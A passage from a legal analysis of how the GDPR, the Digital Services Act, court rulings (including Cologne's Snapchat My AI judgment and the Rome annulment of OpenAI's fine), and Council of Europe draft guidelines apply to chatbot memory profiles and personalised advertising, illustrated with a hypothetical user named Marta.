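A provider also needs a legal basis for the advertising. The main authority is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023). Germany's competition authority had prohibited Meta from combining Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites unless users consented. Meta challenged the order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice whether Meta could rely on a legal basis other than consent.

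The contract will rarely justify using the profile for advertising, because choosing an advertisement is even less indispensable to answering a question than memory is. The Court accepted that personalised advertising can be a legitimate interest of the company, but held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for this without their consent, so their interests prevail over the company's. This reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to chatbots, since people tell them things they would not post online.

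Consent must be freely given. Meta's dominant position did not in itself invalidate consent, but the Court said users must be able to keep using the service if they refuse processing that the contract does not require. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In Opinion 08/2024, the EDPB doubted that large platforms could usually meet this standard if they offered only a choice between consenting and paying. It recommended adding a free option without behavioural advertising.

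A user who refuses personalisation can keep OpenAI's ordinary Free plan with generic advertisements, which is close to what the EDPB recommended. PPC Land reasonably questions whether the free plan without advertisements is good enough, because it allows fewer messages and no image generation, but she does not have to choose that plan. OpenAI's consent model therefore looks easier to defend than a choice between paying and accepting personalised advertising, provided that the prompt is clear and refusing is as easy as agreeing.

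The generic advertisements are more open to challenge. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that relying on legitimate interests as a basis for advertising has led to several disputes in Europe. He also stresses that the policy contains only OpenAI's own view of its legal bases, not a ruling by a court or authority.

### The Snapchat ruling

Three weeks after OpenAI updated its policy, a German court ruled on advertising based on chatbot messages. The defendant was Snap Group Limited, which contracts with German users of the messaging app Snapchat. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is built on ChatGPT. Before people first used My AI, the app told them that the chatbot could use their information to personalise their experience, including advertisements, and they had to press "Okay". The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, sued, arguing that the chatbot encouraged people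 to share personal data, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026).

According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, Snap said in its defence that it processed only non-sensitive data and that the advertisements were contextual, not personalised. It also argued that Article 9 should not apply because it had advised users against sharing sensitive information, so anyone who did so was forcing the data on it.

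The Cologne Regional Court ruled for vzbv on every point on 17 September 2026. It found that My AI invited personal disclosures by telling users they could ask it all kinds of questions, and that most people would never read a warning on a subpage. It cited *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, in which the Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies whether or not a company is looking for sensitive data, and that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. Legitimate interests cannot justify processing that Article 9 prohibits, and pressing "Okay" was not explicit consent. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, emphasises that this holds even when users volunteer the information.

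The ruling could cause problems for OpenAI's generic advertisements, which also depend on the current chat. If Marta asks about tiredness and a meatless diet, OpenAI's software should recognise a health topic and show no advertisement, but it has to analyse her message to do so. The Cologne judges relied on Snap's statement that it used messages to decide *whether* to show an advertisement as well as which one. On a strict reading, even OpenAI's filter would then process health data for advertising. That reading would oddly penalise the step that protects her, and another court might well treat filtering differently.

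The Cologne court also held that Snap could not have relied on legitimate interests even for ordinary data, because it had not told users what those interests were when it collected the data. OpenAI is in a better position on this point too, because its policy names its interests as funding wide access to AI and helping advertisers reach likely customers. The judgment comes from a court of first instance and does not bind courts elsewhere, so its effect on other chatbots is uncertain.

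### Warnings and possible cases

On 1 October 2026, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony published a press release warning of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). Authorities may issue such warnings without accusing a particular company or opening an investigation.

Lower Saxony's data protection authority would not normally lead a case against OpenAI. The company's European controller is in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead authority, as PPC Land notes. The same is true of Meta. It is unclear whether any authority has opened a formal case about advertising in ChatGPT or Meta AI. The Snapchat judgment came from a lawsuit by a consumer organisation, which can sue without waiting for an authority to act.

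### How much history the advertising system may use

Consent does not remove every limit. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems objected to how Facebook selected advertisements for him. Some were aimed at gay men, although he had not stated his sexual orientation on his profile. He had mentioned it at a public panel discussion, and the Austrian Supreme Court asked whether this allowed Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation.

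The Court of Justice held that a public statement may lose the protection of Article 9, but that this does not permit a company to collect and analyse other data about the same subject for personalised advertising.

The Court's other answer, which matters more for chatbots, concerned data minimisation, the GDPR's requirement that controllers use only the data they need. The Court held that this principle prevents a social network from targeting advertising with all the personal data it has obtained, "without restriction as to time" and without distinguishing between types of data. The principle applies whatever the legal basis, so a user's consent to personalised advertising does not permit unlimited use of her history.

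For Marta's provider, that means setting a time limit and sorting the data before it selects advertisements. A chat about walking boots might be useful for a few weeks, but the provider probably doesn't need last year's argument with Jonas to sell her anything. OpenAI refers to "recent chats" on its help page and "past chats" in its European policy, but gives no time limit in either. It will need one if it introduces personalised advertisements in Europe.

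A memory profile makes it harder to limit advertising to recent chats, because it condenses old conversations into sentences that may have no date. If the advertising system ignores chats older than three months but uses the whole profile, a remark from two years ago can still influence which advertisement appears. To prevent this, the time limit would also have to apply to the conversations behind each profile entry.

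### The right to stop direct marketing

Under Article 21(2) and (3), a person can object at any time to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling. The company must then stop using her data for that purpose, without weighing its own interests against hers. It must also tell her about this right clearly and separately from other information.

The GDPR does not define direct marketing. Tanya O'Carroll, a British campaigner, sued Meta after it rejected her objection to targeted advertising on Facebook. Meta argued that its advertisements were not direct marketing because it aimed them at groups rather than individuals. The ICO disagreed, and in 2025 Meta settled and agreed to stop targeting advertisements at her. The settlement set no precedent, but the Austrian courts had already rejected Austrian Post's similar argument that its ratings described only groups.

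If Marta objects, her provider must therefore stop using her memory entries and her vector for personalised advertisements, though it may keep them for recipes. It is less certain whether she can also stop generic advertisements. In *StWL* (C-102/20, 2021), a case under the EU's separate rules on electronic marketing, the Court of Justice held that advertisements shown in people's email inboxes were direct marketing even though software had chosen the recipients at random. An advertisement that a chatbot selects from Marta's question seems at least as direct, although it does not arrive in an inbox.

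OpenAI's policy lists the right to object to direct marketing but does not say whether this covers generic advertisements. According to its help page, users who turn off personalisation still see advertisements based on the current chat. Free users who want no advertisements must accept lower usage limits. If generic advertisements count as direct marketing, OpenAI would in effect be penalising people for using an unconditional right. OpenAI could answer that it has no duty to provide an unlimited free service to people who see no advertisements.

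### Which chatbots the Digital Services Act covers

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for explicit consent. A platform that inferred Marta's politics could not use them to choose her advertisements even if she agreed.

*Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes what appears to be a clear breach on X, the social network. The research group AI Forensics found that X had let advertisers include or exclude people based on sensitive interests. TotalEnergies, an energy company, had excluded users interested in Green politicians, and Dell had excluded those who engaged with content labelled "#lesbian". Nine organisations complained to the national authorities responsible for the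 Act.

The ban covers only online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information at their users' request and disseminate it to the public. Facebook, Instagram and X meet this definition, and Snapchat probably does too because of its public features. If Meta used AI chats to select advertisements for European Facebook feeds, the ban would apply to those advertisements wherever the chats took place.

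ChatGPT is different because most conversations are private. Users can publish a conversation through a link, but public sharing does not count under the Act if it is only a minor and ancillary feature of a service. Regulating ChatGPT's search function as a search engine would not make the ban apply, because Article 26 covers platforms, not search engines. A standalone assistant like Marta's would therefore probably fall outside the ban, although its provider would still need her explicit consent under the GDPR. This exclusion is hard to justify on policy grounds, since a private assistant may hold more information about her beliefs than a social network does.

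### What the providers can answer

The providers' best argument is that people can agree to a second purpose. Article 6(4) requires no compatibility test if the person has consented, and Marta may prefer an ad for a vegetarian cookbook to one for a steakhouse. OpenAI says that advertising pays for free and cheap access, that it does not influence answers, and that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, never chats or memories. Much online advertising spreads personal data across many companies, so a system that keeps a profile inside one company could be an improvement.

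I think this is a good answer for the cookbook. It is weaker for sensitive entries, because a switch for "personalised ads" is no more specific than the memory switch. Few people would likely agree, also, if the provider openly asked to use their political opinions for advertising.

Even if OpenAI keeps Marta's profile inside the company, ad targeting can reveal part of it to an advertiser. Suppose one adult in ten avoids meat, and a campaign reaches only people whose stored memory records that they avoid meat. If Marta clicks and the entries are accurate, the advertiser can be almost sure that she avoids meat. Without the targeting, it could only have assumed a 10% chance. If she then buys something, the advertiser can connect this with her name. A generic advertisement aimed at a narrow topic can reveal information in the same way.

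Providers could avoid much of this by keeping sensitive entries out of the advertising system, instead of only keeping advertisements away from sensitive chats. The filter would have to work better than the one on ChatGPT's memory, where Dash and colleagues found health details despite OpenAI's efforts to keep them out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a different approach with numerical profiles, removing a direction in X's recommender system that matched users' left–right position. Recommendations of accounts to follow became more politically diverse without becoming less relevant. Marta's provider could similarly set her environment weight to zero in the copy of the vector used to select advertisements and keep the 2.0 for answering her questions. It would then have to check that her politics could not still be inferred from the remaining weights.

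## What data protection authorities have done: Replika, OpenAI and guidance on memory

The Lower Saxony authority's warning about chatbot advertising carried no penalty. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, went further. In early 2023 it blocked the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT, and it later fined the companies behind them. A court in Rome has since annulled the ChatGPT fine. Both cases have limited bearing on stored values because the Garante concentrated on legal bases, privacy policies and age checks.

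### Replika

Replika is a companion app run by Luka, a US company. Each user creates a virtual friend, mentor or romantic partner, which remembers things the user has told it. This memory profile is central to the product, because a companion that forgot its user between conversations would be of little use.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. It conditionally suspended the order that June. It then fined Luka €5 million in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

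Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million* reports three main violations. First, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its processing operations, including developing its language model. Its privacy policy referred to contract, consent and legal authorisation without specifying which applied to which operation. The other two violations concerned the privacy policy itself and the app's age checks.

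The finding on legal bases was probably broad enough to cover the user's stored profile, though the profile was not one of these headings. Luka processes personal data whenever its software stores the fact that a user is lonely or has left her church. Because the policy did not match legal bases to operations, she could not know which legal basis Luka had for keeping that fact.

According to the EDPB's notice of the decision, the Garante relied on Articles 5, 6, 12, 13, 24 and 25 of the GDPR. These cover the general principles, legal bases, information for users, and the controller's duty to build data protection into its systems. The list does not include Article 9, on special category data, which is a little surprising for an app where people discuss their health and relationships. It also does not include Articles 15 to 22, so the fine did not punish Luka for withholding a profile from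 a user or refusing to correct one.

Luka has challenged the fine in court. When the Garante Privacy announced the fine, it also said it had opened a new inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. That inquiry could cover users' conversations if Luka trains on them, but its stated subject is the model's training, not what the app remembers about each person.

### The charges against OpenAI

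The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug let some users see the titles of other people's chats. The Garante read about it in the press and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered several measures, including a public information campaign.

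The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November, announcing the fine in December. The judgment in which the Tribunale di Roma (2026) later annulled the decision lists what OpenAI had allegedly done wrong:

- It did not notify the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023 (Article 33).
- It could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started processing personal data for that purpose (Articles 5(2) and 6).
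- Its privacy policy did not inform people adequately (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).
- It had no system for checking users' ages (Articles 24 and 25(1)).
- It did not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023 (Article 83(5)(e)).

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to pay for a second campaign, lasting six months, on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

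None of these charges concerns memory, because ChatGPT's memory did not reach Europe until September 2024. In defending its decision, the Garante said that it covered only infringements OpenAI had completed before 15 February 2024. At that time, ChatGPT kept Europeans' conversations but did not yet turn them into profiles.

The charge about legal bases is also narrower than the one against Luka, since it covers only training. A company that trains a model on web pages needs a legal basis for using the data of everyone mentioned on them, and most of those people have never used ChatGPT. Marta's memory profile raises a different question, because she is a customer and the provider can ask for her consent. She would have learned little from a ruling on training about whether her provider may store "Votes on environmental grounds".

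### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

The court decided the case on the preliminary question of whether the Garante was the right authority to issue the fine. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rules, a company whose processing affects people in several member states deals mainly with the lead authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment. A company with no EU establishment cannot use these rules, so every national authority can act against it separately.

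OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish authority formally recognised that establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges. OpenAI argued that the Irish authority should handle the whole case from then on.

The Garante replied that the move affected only ongoing infringements. It had sent its files on those to the Irish authority. In its view, completed infringements stayed with the authority that was competent when OpenAI committed them.

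The Tribunale di Roma sided with OpenAI in March 2026, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion requested by the French and Swedish authorities. According to that opinion, if a company acquires a main establishment in the European Economic Area before the authority handling a case has issued a final decision, the case moves to the lead authority. In January 2024 the Garante was still ten months away from a final decision.

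The Garante had pointed to a passage in which the EDPB wrote that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also thought the Garante's distinction unworkable, because an authority would have to examine the merits to classify each infringement before it knew whether it had the power to examine them. The distinction could also split one case between two authorities, as it had here.

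This reasoning is fairly convincing as a reading of the text, but it gives companies facing an unwelcome investigation an awkward incentive to open an office in another member state before the decision and so move the case there. The title of PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* suggests that something like this is happening. The dates only partly support that accusation. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary six days before the Garante imposed its ban, but the recognition that decided the case came after the charges.

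The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal. The same article reports a commentary by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the judge never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The court therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the Garante's findings on legal bases and transparency, and the Irish authority could reach the same conclusions or different ones. The judgment also released the guarantee for the full €15 million that OpenAI had provided in exchange for a suspension of the fine.

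The Garante could have taken the case to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, but it is unclear whether it did.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count apparently leaves out the Replika fine, which still stands while Luka's challenge is pending. The Rome ruling would help Luka only if Luka, like OpenAI, had acquired an EU establishment before the Garante's decision. The EDPB's notice classifies the matter as a "national case", which suggests it had not.

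### What the Italian charges would mean for memory

An authority that wanted to examine memory could start with the Garante's complaints about training, which are easy to extend to a stored profile.

A provider must identify its legal basis in advance. Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance, so finding a plausible basis once an authority asks isn't enough. Marta's provider should have a document, dated before it switched memory on, that records whether it relies on contract, consent or legitimate interests, and which Article 9 exception it relies on for political opinions and beliefs. OpenAI's European policy of June 2026, which listed Memory under a purpose with two legal bases, was more precise than the policy for which the Garante fined Luka.

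Age checks matter more once an assistant has a memory. Besides storing a child's conversations, the software may then condense them into statements about what she believes and keep using those statements when she is an adult.

Memory could also make data breaches more serious. The 2023 ChatGPT bug exposed chat titles, which might reveal that someone had asked about a divorce. A similar bug in a memory system could expose a page of conclusions about each person affected. A controller must report a breach to its authority, within 72 hours if possible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception would be hard to apply to a leaked list of people's beliefs and illnesses.

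### Who would decide a case about memory

If Marta's assistant were ChatGPT and she complained to the Belgian authority about her profile, the Irish Data Protection Commission would normally lead the investigation. It would send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including the Belgian one, and the EDPB would settle any serious disagreement among them.

The Rome judgment mentions the exceptions. A national authority can handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, or one that the lead authority declines to take. It can also adopt urgent provisional measures under Article 66, which apply only on its own territory and for no more than three months. The Garante could still block a memory feature in Italy in an emergency, much as it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but it would need the Irish authority or the EDPB to make the block permanent.

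It is unclear whether any authority in the EU or the UK has opened a case specifically about an assistant's memory. Even if several had, a decision by now would be quick compared with the Italian cases. The Garante took 19 months to go from banning ChatGPT to issuing a fine, and 26 months in the Replika case. An investigation that began on the day ChatGPT's memory reached Europe, and took as long as the Replika case, would have ended in November 2026. The version of memory that draws on past chats arrived eight months after the first version.

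Complaints about memory are also less likely than complaints about what a chatbot tells other people. The complaints that noyb brought against OpenAI concerned false statements about named individuals, who had an obvious grievance and could prove it with a screenshot. A user who finds an unwelcome entry in her memory list can usually delete it in a few seconds, and then has little reason to complain to an authority. If the provider instead holds a preference vector that she cannot see, she may have much better grounds to complain without knowing it. Authorities can investigate without a complaint, as the Garante did in 2023, but in that case a newspaper report about a bug had alerted it.

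The Irish authority's lead role does not extend to the UK, which has left the one-stop shop. The ICO could therefore investigate ChatGPT's memory without consulting the Irish authority.

### The EDPB's taskforce

In April 2023, two weeks after the Italian ban, the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate national authorities' investigations of ChatGPT. The taskforce published its preliminary views in May 2024, dividing OpenAI's processing into five stages: collecting training data, preparing them, training the model, handling prompts and answers, and training on users' prompts. A memory entry fits none of these very well, because it comes from one prompt and affects the answers to many others.

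One of the taskforce's conclusions is still relevant to memory. It wrote that OpenAI cannot shift its responsibility to users with a clause in its terms making them answerable for what they type. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public has to assume that people will eventually enter personal data. The Cologne court took a similar view of Snap's warnings two years later. By the same logic, OpenAI's current notice that memory can include sensitive information users share does not relieve the company of its duties when they do.

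The EDPB's later work on generative AI still focuses on how companies build models. Opinion 28/2024 dealt with models trained on personal data. In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines on collecting training data from websites, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. A body outside the EU is a better source of guidance that discusses memory directly.

### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

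The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including Belgium and the UK. It administers Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty, and its modernised version, Convention 108+. A committee of the treaty's parties is preparing guidelines on how Convention 108+ applies to systems built on large language models. The work grew out of the Council's *Expert Report on Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models*, which Isabel Barberá and Murielle Popa-Fabre presented to the committee in June 2025.

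The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (version of May 2026) distinguish between risks from a model and risks from the system around it. Reproducing a phone number memorised in training is a risk from the model, while "persistent user profiling" through memory and interaction history is a risk from the system. A provider therefore cannot answer a complaint about memory by showing that its model is anonymous.

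The guidance treats memory as serving the provider as well as the user, since companies may use stored interaction history to improve or develop products as well as to personalise answers. It warns that memory systems and "silent feedback loops" weaken people's control over consent, how long a company keeps their data and what it later does with that data. Removing an opt-out or making deletion tools hard to reach makes this worse.

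They also explain why people may not notice that an assistant is profiling them. Traditional profiling often feels like stereotyping, as when a shop shows someone adverts for people of her age. A system that continuously adapts to her may feel like help or companionship, while showing her less of how it analyses her. Replika is the obvious example, although the drafters don't name it. They add that people who disclose more get better personalisation, so users have a reason to keep adding to their own profiles.

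The draft uses the term "predictive data-caging" for systems that continuously model and nudge a person, so that each piece of data she leaves narrows what she sees next. Marta's vector could have this effect if the provider mostly shows her answers that score well on the environment. She would then have fewer chances to choose anything else, and her choices would seem to confirm the weight of 2.0.

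The drafters cite research by Park and colleagues at Stanford as evidence of how well such systems can predict people. They say AI agents simulated people's behaviour with up to 80% accuracy after two hours of interviews, and with 60% accuracy from only basic demographic information. The 20-point gap gives a rough idea of what a personal record adds to a group average like Austrian Post's, but it may not carry over to chatbot memory. A year of Marta's chats is much longer than a two-hour interview, but most of her messages are about dinner, while an interviewer asks about a person's life and beliefs.

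### The August revision

A revised draft followed on 26 August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* that the draft runs to more than 30 pages and covers six stages of a system's life, from the creation of the model to its retirement. It lists memory functions that keep conversation history indefinitely among the risks of the stage in which people use the system.

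The revision states that a system may process personal data between the initial input and the final output even if neither contains any. This is particularly relevant to preference vectors. When Marta asks what her city should do about traffic in the old centre, neither her question nor answer A identifies anyone, but the software used her vector to choose that answer. An auditor who read only the conversation would miss that use of her data.

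The revised draft also has a section on AI agents, meaning systems that select their own steps and use tools to carry them out. Rijo lists several recommendations. Controllers should keep an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow, give each agent only the credentials it needs for its task, and be able to revoke those credentials at once. They should separate permission to read data from permission to change, send or delete it. Before an agent does something significant or irreversible, a person with real authority to stop it should review the action.

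Under these rules, the agent that buys Marta's walking boots could read her shoe size and budget but not her voting entry, which it doesn't need. Permission to read "avoids meat for ethical reasons", so that it can avoid leather, would not allow it to pass that sentence on to the shop. The inventory would also help Marta exercise her rights, because a provider can't give her a complete copy of its agents' notes about her, or delete them all, if it doesn't know where they are kept.

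### How much legal force the guidelines would have

The guidelines would not bind anyone. Rijo reports that the August draft only interprets Convention 108+ and creates no new rights or obligations. The convention itself has not been in force because it needs 38 ratifications and had 34, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) on the committee's June meeting.

It is also unclear whether the committee has adopted the guidelines on language models. In June it asked national delegations for comments, planning "further discussions" at its next meetings. It was more definite about separate guidelines on neuroscience, which it planned to finalise and adopt in November. Rijo nevertheless expected the language model guidelines to be put forward for adoption at the plenary meeting scheduled for 18–20 November 2026.

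Non-binding guidance can still matter a great deal in court. The EDPB opinion that led the Rome court to overturn the Garante's €15 million fine was not binding, as the court acknowledged, but the court treated it as an authoritative guide to interpreting the GDPR. The Council of Europe's guidelines would have less authority before an EU court because they interpret a different treaty. However, their principles are close to the GDPR's, and many members of the committee work for the national authorities that enforce the GDPR.

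### What the guidance asks for and what the fines punished

The Italian decisions and the Council of Europe's drafts cover some of the same duties, but the drafts go well beyond the Garante's charges on the duties that matter most for a stored profile.

| Subject | Council of Europe drafts | Replika fine (2025) | ChatGPT fine (annulled 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Lawful processing for specified purposes | Not properly identified for various operations | Not shown for training |
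| Information | Clear explanations in addition to a privacy notice | Inadequate privacy policy | Inadequate privacy policy |
| Children | Particular caution | Inadequate age checks | No age checks |
| Retention | Warning against keeping chat history indefinitely | Not among the main violations | Not charged |
| Separation of contexts | Warning against reusing data from one application in another | Not among the main violations | Not charged |
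| User controls | Usable ways to opt out, correct and delete | No article on users' rights cited | Not charged |
| Impact assessment | Before processing starts and throughout the system's life | Article 35 not cited | Not charged |

The explanation may be partly practical. Investigators can read a privacy policy, or open an account with a false date of birth, without the company's help. But they need access to the company's databases, and to people who can explain them, to find out how long it keeps memory entries or whether a remark made in a health app influences the answers in a shopping app.

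The drafts are also less concrete than they look in the table. The May version contains no retention period, so a provider could not tell from it whether to delete "avoids meat" after six months or six years. The right period presumably depends on the entry. A note that Marta is travelling to Singapore in July has no use by September, but a dietary rule stays useful for as long as she follows it. A provider could address this by giving each kind of entry its own expiry date and asking her to confirm the lasting ones once a year.

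Separating contexts is harder to reconcile with what people want from an assistant, because memory is meant to carry facts from one conversation to another. Marta would be annoyed if the assistant forgot her diet whenever she switched from recipes to restaurants, but she would probably object if it used the argument with Jonas to write her a job application. A workable rule might let the assistant use ordinary preferences in any context and sensitive entries only in the context where they arose. The provider would then have to recognise the sensitive entries, which OpenAI has not done reliably.

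Authorities can enforce most of this without waiting for the guidelines. The GDPR already forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Article 25, which the Garante used against both companies over age checks, also requires controllers to process only the necessary data by default. That could support a rule that memory starts switched off. Article 35 requires an impact assessment for large-scale processing of special category data. If about 7% of ChatGPT's memory entries involve such data, as Dash and colleagues found, a service with many millions of users almost certainly processes it on a large scale.

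Under the guidance, a company may not treat one of these assessments as permission to proceed, since the result may be that it should redesign or drop a feature. It also has to repeat the assessment when the system changes. ChatGPT's move from saved memories to dreaming in June 2026 is such a change. For the old list, OpenAI would have needed to consider what happens if an entry is wrong or leaks. For the new design, it would also need to consider what the software might conclude from hundreds of chats taken together, and whether a user could find out.

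## Changing the rules: the EU's Digital Omnibus, the UK and California

Marta's rights over her profile come from the GDPR, which the EU may soon amend. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed two packages of changes to digital legislation, which McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* (2025) summarises. The package on the AI Act became law in July 2026. The other, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and needs approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

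The Digital Omnibus changes that matter most for stored user values concern the definition of personal data, automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, and a company's grounds for refusing an access request. The UK and California have already passed laws on some of the same subjects.

### A definition that depends on who holds the data

The Commission wanted to amend the GDPR so that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone else can. This mostly repeats the relative approach of the Single Resolution Board judgment, but it differs on transfers.

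If a researcher holds Marta's vector without her name or the key, and sends it to a data broker that could match it to her, the transfer counts as processing personal data under the judgment. Under the Commission's text, however, the vector would be personal data only for the broker, so the GDPR would not apply when the researcher sent it.

The change would make little difference to Marta's memory profile or her vector while her provider holds them, because the provider can always identify her through her account. It would matter more for copies without names, and vectors are easier to strip of identifying details than sentences about someone's life.

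The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in a joint opinion of February 2026. According to White, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of conference slides, lists the rules on reporting data breaches among the changes in the package that the two bodies supported.

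The Council dropped the new definition in its compromise text of 20 February. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and noted that the Council had also removed the Commission's proposed power to set rules on pseudonymisation. In April the Council's presidency explained that most governments wanted to keep the existing definition (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

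The relative approach then returned in a different article. A draft negotiating position of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains a new Article 29a. It accepts that pseudonymisation may prevent anyone except the controller from identifying a person, so that for them the person is no longer identifiable. It also sets two limits:

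- The rule does not cover processors, so a cloud host that stores Marta's vector for her provider could not rely on it.
- If a recipient passes the data on and the next holder might be able to identify her, both the transfer and the later processing count as processing data about an identifiable person.

These limits bring the draft close to the EDPB's interpretation of the SRB judgment. The researcher could still treat an isolated vector as anonymous, but not when sending it to the broker.

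The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (document ST 14756/26). It keeps the definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition stays the same only on the surface. This describes the drafting fairly, since a rule about when data stop being identifiable affects the definition wherever the rule is placed. But if the October text kept both limits from June, it would change little for Marta's vector, because the Court of Justice has already accepted the relative approach.

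### Automated decisions that a human could make

Article 22 currently allows a company to leave a significant decision to software if this is necessary for a contract, and authorities interpret "necessary" strictly. The Commission proposes to let companies use this exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

Suppose Marta asks a shop's software assistant to let her pay for a €900 bicycle in instalments, and it refuses because her vector suggests that she is careless with money. If the shop receives 5,000 such requests a day and an employee can handle 40, it would need 125 employees to decide them, so it can reasonably argue that automation is necessary. A shop with 40 requests a day would need only one employee. It would probably fail the necessity test under the present strict reading, but it could still use software under the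 Commission's wording.

The shop would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, and Marta could argue that a credit check does not require a model of her values. She would also keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

The change would not allow decisions based on "Votes on environmental grounds", because the stricter rule for special category data would remain in place. The Commission's wording would therefore matter mostly for values that are not protected beliefs, such as caution or thrift.

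The Commission also wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under certain conditions. EDRi (2026) objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. "Forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" logically cover the same cases, but the wording could still influence judges, who tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. EDRi's more practical concern is that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, and human review a formality.

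The joint opinion also recommended that lawmakers preserve the prohibition in principle, and the Council's February compromise kept the structure of Article 22. By April, however, the presidency had put the Commission's view of contracts into a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law. According to the recital, a decision made by software can be necessary for a contract even if there are other ways to make the decision.

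The June draft kept that recital. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) does not mention Article 22 in its summary of the October position. This suggests that the Council did not reopen the article's structure, although a news summary could easily leave out a recital. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". The small shop would have a weaker defence than under the Commission's text, but a stronger one than it has now.

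### Refusing an access request

A company can already refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" access request or charge a fee. The Commission wanted to let companies do the same if someone abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company would have to show only reasonable grounds for believing that a request was excessive. The Commission added in a recital that overly broad requests should also count as excessive.

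This could have caused serious problems for people with stored profiles. Marta might want her data so she can switch to another assistant or find out why an employer rejected her. A provider could argue that neither purpose has much to do with data protection. It might also call a request for "everything you have concluded about me" too broad, even though she cannot ask for specific inferences without knowing what they are.

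OpenAI could also have argued that the people who requested their data for Dash and colleagues' study did so for research rather than to protect their data. But according to Mondaq, the Commission's text still required an "abuse" of the right. An ordinary request with a second purpose might not have counted as abuse.

The Court of Justice has long allowed people to request their personal data for reasons unrelated to data protection. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), a patient in Germany wanted his dental records because he suspected malpractice. The Court held that his dentist had to give him a first copy free of charge even if he intended to use it in a lawsuit.

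*Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), decided in March 2026, shows the limit of the right of access. A man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, and sent an access request thirteen days later. The company refused, citing online reports that he regularly subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed damages. He demanded at least €1,000 in compensation.

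The Court held that even a first access request can be excessive. The company must prove that the person made the request to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to learn about the processing and check whether it was lawful. A court may consider why the person supplied the data, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved. Public reports about similar requests can support the company's case if other evidence confirms them. The Court also held that a breach of the right of access can entitle someone to damages, but not if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage.

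This ruling is unlikely to defeat Marta's request, because she has used her assistant for a year and wants to know what it stores. Her request would remain legitimate even if she later sued over the answer. A person who opened accounts with 20 chatbots, told each one how he voted and demanded damages from every provider two weeks later would look much more like the newsletter subscriber.

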